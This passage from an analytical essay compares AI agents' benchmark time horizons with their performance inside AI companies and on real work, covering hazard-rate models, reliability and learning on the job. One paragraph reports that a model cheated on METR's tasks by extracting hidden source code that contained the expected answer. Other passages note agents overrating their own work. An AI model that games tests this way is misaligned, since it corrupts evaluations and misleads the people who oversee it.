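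Since September 2026, outsiders have been able to compare such estimates with work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the results. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

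OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

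Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

In a November 2026 post, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam converted both companies' data into time horizons. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He concluded that the popular charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

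### Checking the 33-fold gap

The published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure for OpenAI. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task's length doubles. Fitting such a curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, and placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
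|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This calculation uses only two data points per month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Naam also raised his figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, an adjustment this calculation leaves out. Still, the result for October is close to his, so 16 minutes seems a reasonable estimate from OpenAI's data.

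The benchmark figure in his ratio is less certain. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but the longest horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam estimates the longer horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five-point increase. Nobody knows whether that rule still holds for the newest models.

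The two sides also count human time differently. METR's lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, and the forecasters he criticises had said there might be a large difference of this kind. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining discrepancy is only three- or fourfold. But an employer who reads a nine-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work would still be wrong by a factor of 33.

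Requiring 80% success rather than 50% widens the gap further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same week as Naam's post, reported new METR results with much longer tasks. According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually are, 40 hours is about 18 times the horizon that OpenAI's data imply.

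The threshold matters even more for the rate of improvement. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The table also shows the 80% horizon hardly changing between March and October, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in those seven months. It doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's benchmark but still very fast. The two measures diverge because agents improved most on the longer tasks. Agents may also fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. If an agent fails three quarters of the tasks in some field, those failures will lower its overall success rate even when the tasks are short.

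OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. Researchers choose what to delegate, and the company warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit agents. The classifier may also overrate the agents' work, as the Remote Labor Index judge did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. If the classifier missed such mistakes, the true gap would be larger than Naam's.

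METR's new tests support the broader point that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said he wasn't surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

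Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic from the same month. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam rightly criticises Anthropic for having some of the key evidence removed from the public version, but a doubling of speed is compatible with his numbers. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot and the researcher can try again.

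OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. People at an AI company may overrate its tools, but it is hard to believe they would give up so many colleagues for help with 15-minute tasks.

### Gains that memory can't explain

Contamination can't explain the results on new problems. The olympiad and programming finals of 2025 used problems written for those events. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to remember, and Lean rejects an argument that is plausible but not valid. The mistaken claim about Erdős problems in 2025 was possible only because published solutions already existed.

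Tests on practical problems show the same pattern, with much smaller gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models the record-holding method from March 2026 and asked them to improve it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

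This test shows how careless measurement could have made the older models appear to improve when they hadn't. It also shows that the newer models did improve, by a standard they couldn't have met through memorization or lenient grading. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is further evidence of real improvement, because people judged the work and most of the projects are private.

### How much of the gap inflated scores explain

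Inflated scores explain almost none of the gap in mathematics but a good deal more of it in programming. In METR's merge study, expert reviewers rejected about half of the apparent successes on a leading benchmark, although the models might have fixed some of them if given a chance to revise. Treating time horizons as hours of an experienced employee's work would have been a much larger error, perhaps more than tenfold.

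Even errors this large amount to fairly short delays while the models keep improving. A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the pace of METR's benchmark, or about two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon grows much more slowly, so work that needs high reliability could lag well behind.

Inflated scores also can't explain why firms report so little effect from AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment. Even if maintainers would merge only half of the code changes that a benchmark counts as successful, that is still a great deal of usable code.

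## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets a whole task of n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. To complete 99% of hundred-step tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

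The same model can therefore look nearly perfect on short questions and useless for a week's work. The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more likely, and that nobody corrects errors. None of these assumptions is quite true of real work, and much of the disagreement is about how much that matters.

### A half-life for AI agents

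Real tasks don't divide into an agreed number of steps, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measured a task's length by how long it takes a human, as METR does. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of task length, given that none has occurred yet.

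Let S(t) be the probability that an agent completes a task that takes a skilled human time t. If the hazard rate never changes, it makes no difference whether we treat an hour's work as one task or as two half-hour tasks in a row, so S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). Only an exponential curve behaves like this. Call the 50% horizon T, so that S(T) = 1/2, and the curve must be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the law of radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. It explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

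The curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of T, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine in the success rate (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten.

Ord compared his model's prediction with METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25. His model predicts 0.32, and Ord thought the difference was within the noise. Across AI models, his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter.

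A constant hazard rate fitted people badly. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard rate they would succeed only 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

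### A hazard rate that falls

Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and came to about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the time spent on the task doubles. At k = 0.37, it drops by about a third, and people would be expected to succeed on 22% of 12-hour tasks, which matches what METR saw.

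Ord accepted the result on 4 February 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that k had hardly changed over the years. Newer models make fewer fatal errors at every stage of a task, but the shape of their curve has not become more like the human one.

A low k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Employers mostly care about the shorter tasks, since few would hand an AI work it fails at half the time.

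### METR's time horizons

METR runs a model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and its tasks include machine learning and cybersecurity as well as general software engineering. Lee gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
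| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. METR's original 2025 paper found slower growth since 2019, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most estimates stayed within their old margins of error, but recent growth was about tenfold a year, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months.

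By spring 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on METR's tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the model's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores such attempts, but considers neither figure reliable. The much longer tasks that METR introduced in November let it measure longer horizons, but they can't stop a model from cheating.

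### From sixteen hours to fifty seconds

The table shows the longest tasks that a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the lower bound for Mythos Preview, could complete at higher success rates. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, METR's value for Mythos Preview (the chart that Naam reproduced shows four hours).

| Success rate required | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
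|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Date of an 8-hour horizon at 99% | early 2028 | mid-2029 | summer 2028 |

The dates are based on the assumption that every horizon doubles every four months from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart. With a constant hazard rate, the horizon must double 5.1 times to grow from 14 minutes to a working day, which would take about 20 months. With the Weibull curve, it starts at 50 seconds and must double 9.2 times, which would take about 37 months.

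METR's measured 80% horizon falls between the other two curves, so it doesn't show which is right. We have no measurement at 99%. METR explains that this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If a model really failed one task in a hundred, one broken task in every hundred would double its apparent failure rate.

Ord says METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but he finds the Weibull more plausible before considering the data. In the fits he discusses, the two curves give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

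The Weibull curve's most pessimistic figures are also doubtful. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second, which is implausible. The curve describes people well at 12 hours but poorly at very short lengths, so its 50-second figure for AI may be too low as well.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

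The hazard rate may only appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, which are easier. Its hazard rate is constant within every task. Averaged over all tasks, the agent fails 27% of the time in the first hour, but if it has survived eight hours, it has only a 4.5% chance of failing in the ninth, because almost all the attempts still running are at the easier tasks. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

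Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the hazard rate is constant or falls within a task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally hard two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls, the two-hour run should succeed more often, because the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first.

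Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the 95% interval indicated a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the intervals indicated a rising one. In the newer data, most of the ten leading models again show a rise, but none does when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. The method also assumes that repeated runs fail independently and that a long task is like a short one continued. The data can't confirm either assumption, and long tasks might instead be harder per minute. I would treat a rising hazard rate as possible and a falling one as unproven.

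METR says that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, where the model succeeds about half the time on average, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks the model reliably completes could give it those and keep the others. It would need more than six trials of each task to be sure, though, because a model with a true success rate of 90% passes all six more than half the time.

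In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow hidden chains of links, where each link became visible only after the model inspected the one before. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with two or four steps, but only 20% of the time with eight and 7% with 16. No model succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16 steps. In related tasks, models deteriorated faster when they had less text to keep track of, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the amount of text.

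Most of these models were small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error at the next step in runs that have had none so far. But agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, and an early error can make every later step wrong, so accuracy could fall over a run even if the hazard rate stayed constant.

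### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model with an 80% chance of success at a task will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time, but it will succeed on all five only 33% of the time. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. One success is enough for an open mathematical problem, if somebody can recognise it, but a company that uses an agent for refunds needs the agent to succeed every time.

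*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this second kind of performance has improved. The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

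Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when someone reworded the request.

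Recent models did break fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were wrong, and an employer would need such a guide to check only the doubtful ones.

The headline result is easy to misread because Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A model that fails every time scores a perfect 1. A model that improves from 20% to 80% on every task keeps the same score, 0.36, although its chance of succeeding five times out of five rises from 0.03% to 33%. Reliability measured this way can therefore improve only slightly while the number of tasks a model can do dependably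 increases greatly. The study also used one scaffold per benchmark, and better scaffolds might have made the agents more reliable.

Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that bears more directly on usefulness. On METR's tasks, a model's ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to about five months of progress. With a constant hazard rate and equally hard tasks, the ordinary horizon would be four times as long.

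### Repairs and checkers

Agents often notice and fix their own errors. This is consistent with the hazard-rate models, which count only fatal errors, but it can greatly change the success rates they predict. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps. If it never repairs any, it completes 37% of hundred-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%, and its horizon is ten times as long even though it makes mistakes just as often.

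An outside checker can also keep errors from accumulating. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had about 17 million lines. Even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of error, an unchecked proof of that length would be error-free about once in 24 million attempts. Lean made the proof possible by rejecting faulty steps so that the model could try again. This helps explain how AI could produce enormous proofs while still failing at three-hour office tasks.

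Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The first agent then revises until the critic finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. But the best model still failed on most projects, and a critic built from a similar model may miss the same flaws, as the center's automated judge did. Repeated attempts also cost money and don't help with tasks a model always fails.

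### Work where length hardly matters

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken professionals, and found that the models' success rate was flat or slightly higher for longer projects. It concluded that the idea of a time horizon doesn't fit this kind of work. Transcribing music or testing a game can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while a model may need only minutes for coding or digital art that takes a professional hours.

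MIT FutureTech's study of workplace tasks also found that success rates were only about eight percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Under a constant hazard rate, the same increase in length would cut a model's success rate from 50% to 0.1%.

METR's definition of a task probably accounts for part of the difference. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits into independent pieces. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A freelance project, however, may take 40 hours because it involves a lot of drawing. Length could still matter within a single trade, since the center's chart pools many trades and is based on few successes. Still, the engagement ring failed because of its prongs, a flaw that can be explained without accumulated errors.

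### How fast this part of the gap should close

For long tasks whose parts depend on one another, the delay between models succeeding half the time and succeeding often enough for real work depends mainly on how much reliability the work requires. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they reach 80% reliability at a given length seven months after they reach 50%, assuming a constant hazard rate, or 11 months after under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. For 99% reliability, the delay is two years with a constant hazard rate and nearly three and a half under the Weibull curve. For 99.9%, it is about three years and just over five, respectively.

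These delays assume that the high-reliability horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects them to, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon started from a much lower level and hardly changed between March and October 2026. Better checking could shorten the delays. Assuming a constant hazard rate, catching nine in ten of the fatal errors that models now miss would alone equal 13 months of progress.

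Accumulating errors thus explain well why firms don't leave agents alone with a week-long software project, but not why firms hand over so few short tasks. An 80% horizon of three hours would cover many of the separate tasks an office worker does in a day, if those tasks resembled METR's tidy ones and somebody checked the results.

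## Missing context and learning on the job

Many office tasks are short enough for current models, but their written instructions rarely include all the context the worker needs, meaning knowledge of the organisation, its people and its earlier decisions. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, mostly come with complete instructions. If a manager asks somebody to "send the client the usual summary", a newcomer has to find out which client, what the summary normally contains and what to leave out. A model can write well and still get all of this wrong. Explaining these details to the model can take longer than writing the summary, which is partly why firms hand over so few short tasks.

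Some context is in files that the model can't open, such as last month's summary on a shared drive. Some exists only in people's heads, like the account manager's memory that a client hates charts. After months in a job, people also develop tacit knowledge, which they use without putting it into words and may be unable to describe even when asked. A model can read the files if somebody grants it access, and it can ask the account manager about the charts, but neither will give it tacit knowledge of the job.

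### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks this last gap is the main reason large companies haven't transformed their work with AI. In a June 2025 essay for the podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Models should be good at these tasks, which are short and involve only reading and writing text. He rated the results five out of ten and still paid people to do the work.

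His argument works even if models are very capable. Suppose a model starts out better than the average new employee. The employee takes in her manager's comments, examines her mistakes and picks up small improvements, so after six months she is far better. The model is no better than it was on the first day. Its user can write longer instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Developers can also train a model further, but his video editors became very good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their job.

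Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the new versions, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Some coding agents summarise long sessions to preserve what matters, but Patel found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stopped, because collecting the data was easy enough and worth the money. Patel replied that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, for any white-collar work.

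Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply below the essay, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought people and models differ in degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could work the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that fairly simple extra training would fix models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks, and that on most useful tasks in 2025, models were failing for other reasons. Another commenter, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

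The saxophone comparison probably makes office work look too hard to teach. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to explain in words, but the reason for Patel's optimisation would presumably have fitted into a sentence. The difficulty was knowing which details from a long session would matter later. Patel's editors fit the comparison better, since much of their skill is judging what his audience will like.

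### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with people who had plenty of context. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and completed 246 of them, each taking two hours on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

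Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers' mistaken belief helps explain the slowdown, because they were free to ignore the AI and would presumably have done so more often if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

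Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was this excessive optimism. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The fifth cause was that the AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. One developer said it behaved like a new contributor and put changes in the wrong places. Another said a model wouldn't have the context to keep a particular line of code that was there for an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and that this was very hard to explain to it.

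The evidence on tacit knowledge comes from what developers said, so it can't show how much of the 19% slowdown was due to missing context. The data on familiarity are slightly better. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well, though the subgroups were small. AI could also help when the developer lacked knowledge. One developer estimated that it had saved him three hours when he was using Git hooks for the first time, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow.

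The result is now history. Becker and colleagues themselves warned that it didn't apply to most software work or to future models.

### The follow-up and later results

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had changed task time by -18% for the returning developers (confidence interval -38% to +9%) and by -4% for the new ones (-15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time.

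METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers liked AI so much that they avoided working without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

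A blogger's re-analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speed-up might have been even larger on the tasks they held back. But if these estimates are right, developers still expected too much from AI on the tasks they did submit.

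AI's estimated effect on the returning developers went from making them 19% slower to making them 18% faster within about a year, although the models had not learned on the job. This bears directly on Patel's argument because, if the change is real, better models can make up for a good deal of missing context, perhaps by reading more of the code. The evidence for the change is weak because the two confidence intervals overlap and the selection of tasks changed.

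Newer results are more positive but reveal little about context. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. Such reports deserve caution because developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's own staff, who know about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group.

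METR then gave everyone the same task, so that nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. The first trial was so informative because participants worked on projects they had known for years, and in this one they didn't.

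METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic has a similar limitation. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence for a doubled pace of progress comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Three tasks at Epoch

Individual failures can show more clearly what was missing. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three of the organisation's tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

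One task was to rebuild the web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. Claude Code had the information it needed: the research paper, the original page and descriptions of the graphs. It produced a working page, but many of the predictions were far off and the page lacked a feature for comparing settings. Missing context therefore explains little of the failure. Ho thought the hardest part was probably the model's difficult numerical code.

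For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from survey results, with Epoch's earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, much as colleagues do for him. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather start from scratch. He blamed the result partly on Claude's limited knowledge of his preferences and partly on its weak data analysis and graphing.

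The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. These failures were mostly due to weak computer use. Ho cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to work through what it sees on a screen. A little context would also have helped, because Substack doesn't import footnotes properly, something a new colleague would need to be told once.

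Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He expected that giving AI context about his preferences would be fairly easy. In Epoch's later test, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had examples to follow, which suggests this may be harder than he expected.

### Longer inputs and stored notes

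The simplest reply to Patel is to give the model more to read, but models don't use everything in a long input equally well. A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, and a large enough window could hold years of a firm's emails and documents. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes experiments by the blog Developer Way in which Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 became less consistent as the input grew. In one experiment, information in the middle was more likely to be missed or mixed up with other material.

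An agent with access to company records can look up just the information it needs. On APEX-Agents, where agents must search untidy files, the best success rate roughly doubled between January and June 2026. This is good evidence that models are getting better at finding context that somebody has written down.

Agents can also keep notes on their own work. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its commercial agent products. After each task, the system extracts one to three short lessons, which it later merges into general guidelines. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate by 9.5 percentage points and its scenario completion rate by 16.1 points. A scenario counts only if the agent completes every variant of the task, so the notes also seem to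 have made the model more dependable.

But more notes don't help every model, and a memory can supply lessons where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shared memory that supplies a rule learned from one kind of programming error when the agent faces unrelated errors. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) cites research in which letting memory grow without limit made agents worse, because mistakes in the notes spread to later work.

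Notes have one clear advantage over an employee's experience, in that a firm could keep using good notes when it changes models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the experience one model had stored was useful to other models too, much as if Patel's next saxophone student had read the notes and played better.

### A test of learning across assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by the CLE Team, comes closer to testing what Patel described. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five linked assignments. In one series, an agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security review and writes a notice to customers, reusing earlier findings along the way. To pass an assignment and reach the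 next, it must meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series when given a second try after feedback on the kind of error it had made. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, so some models could use the feedback much better than others.

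These scores don't directly measure learning. A system with a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five about 24% of the time even if it learned nothing, and Opus 5's rate was almost exactly that. To measure the value of memory, researchers would have to run the same systems again and wipe their memories before each series. The CLE Team describes such a comparison but doesn't report one. It did run the same six models in two scaffolds, and with feedback they averaged 28.2% in one and 16.8% in the other. Some of that difference may come from how the scaffolds store and reuse experience, but scaffolds differ in other ways too.

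### Training on the job itself

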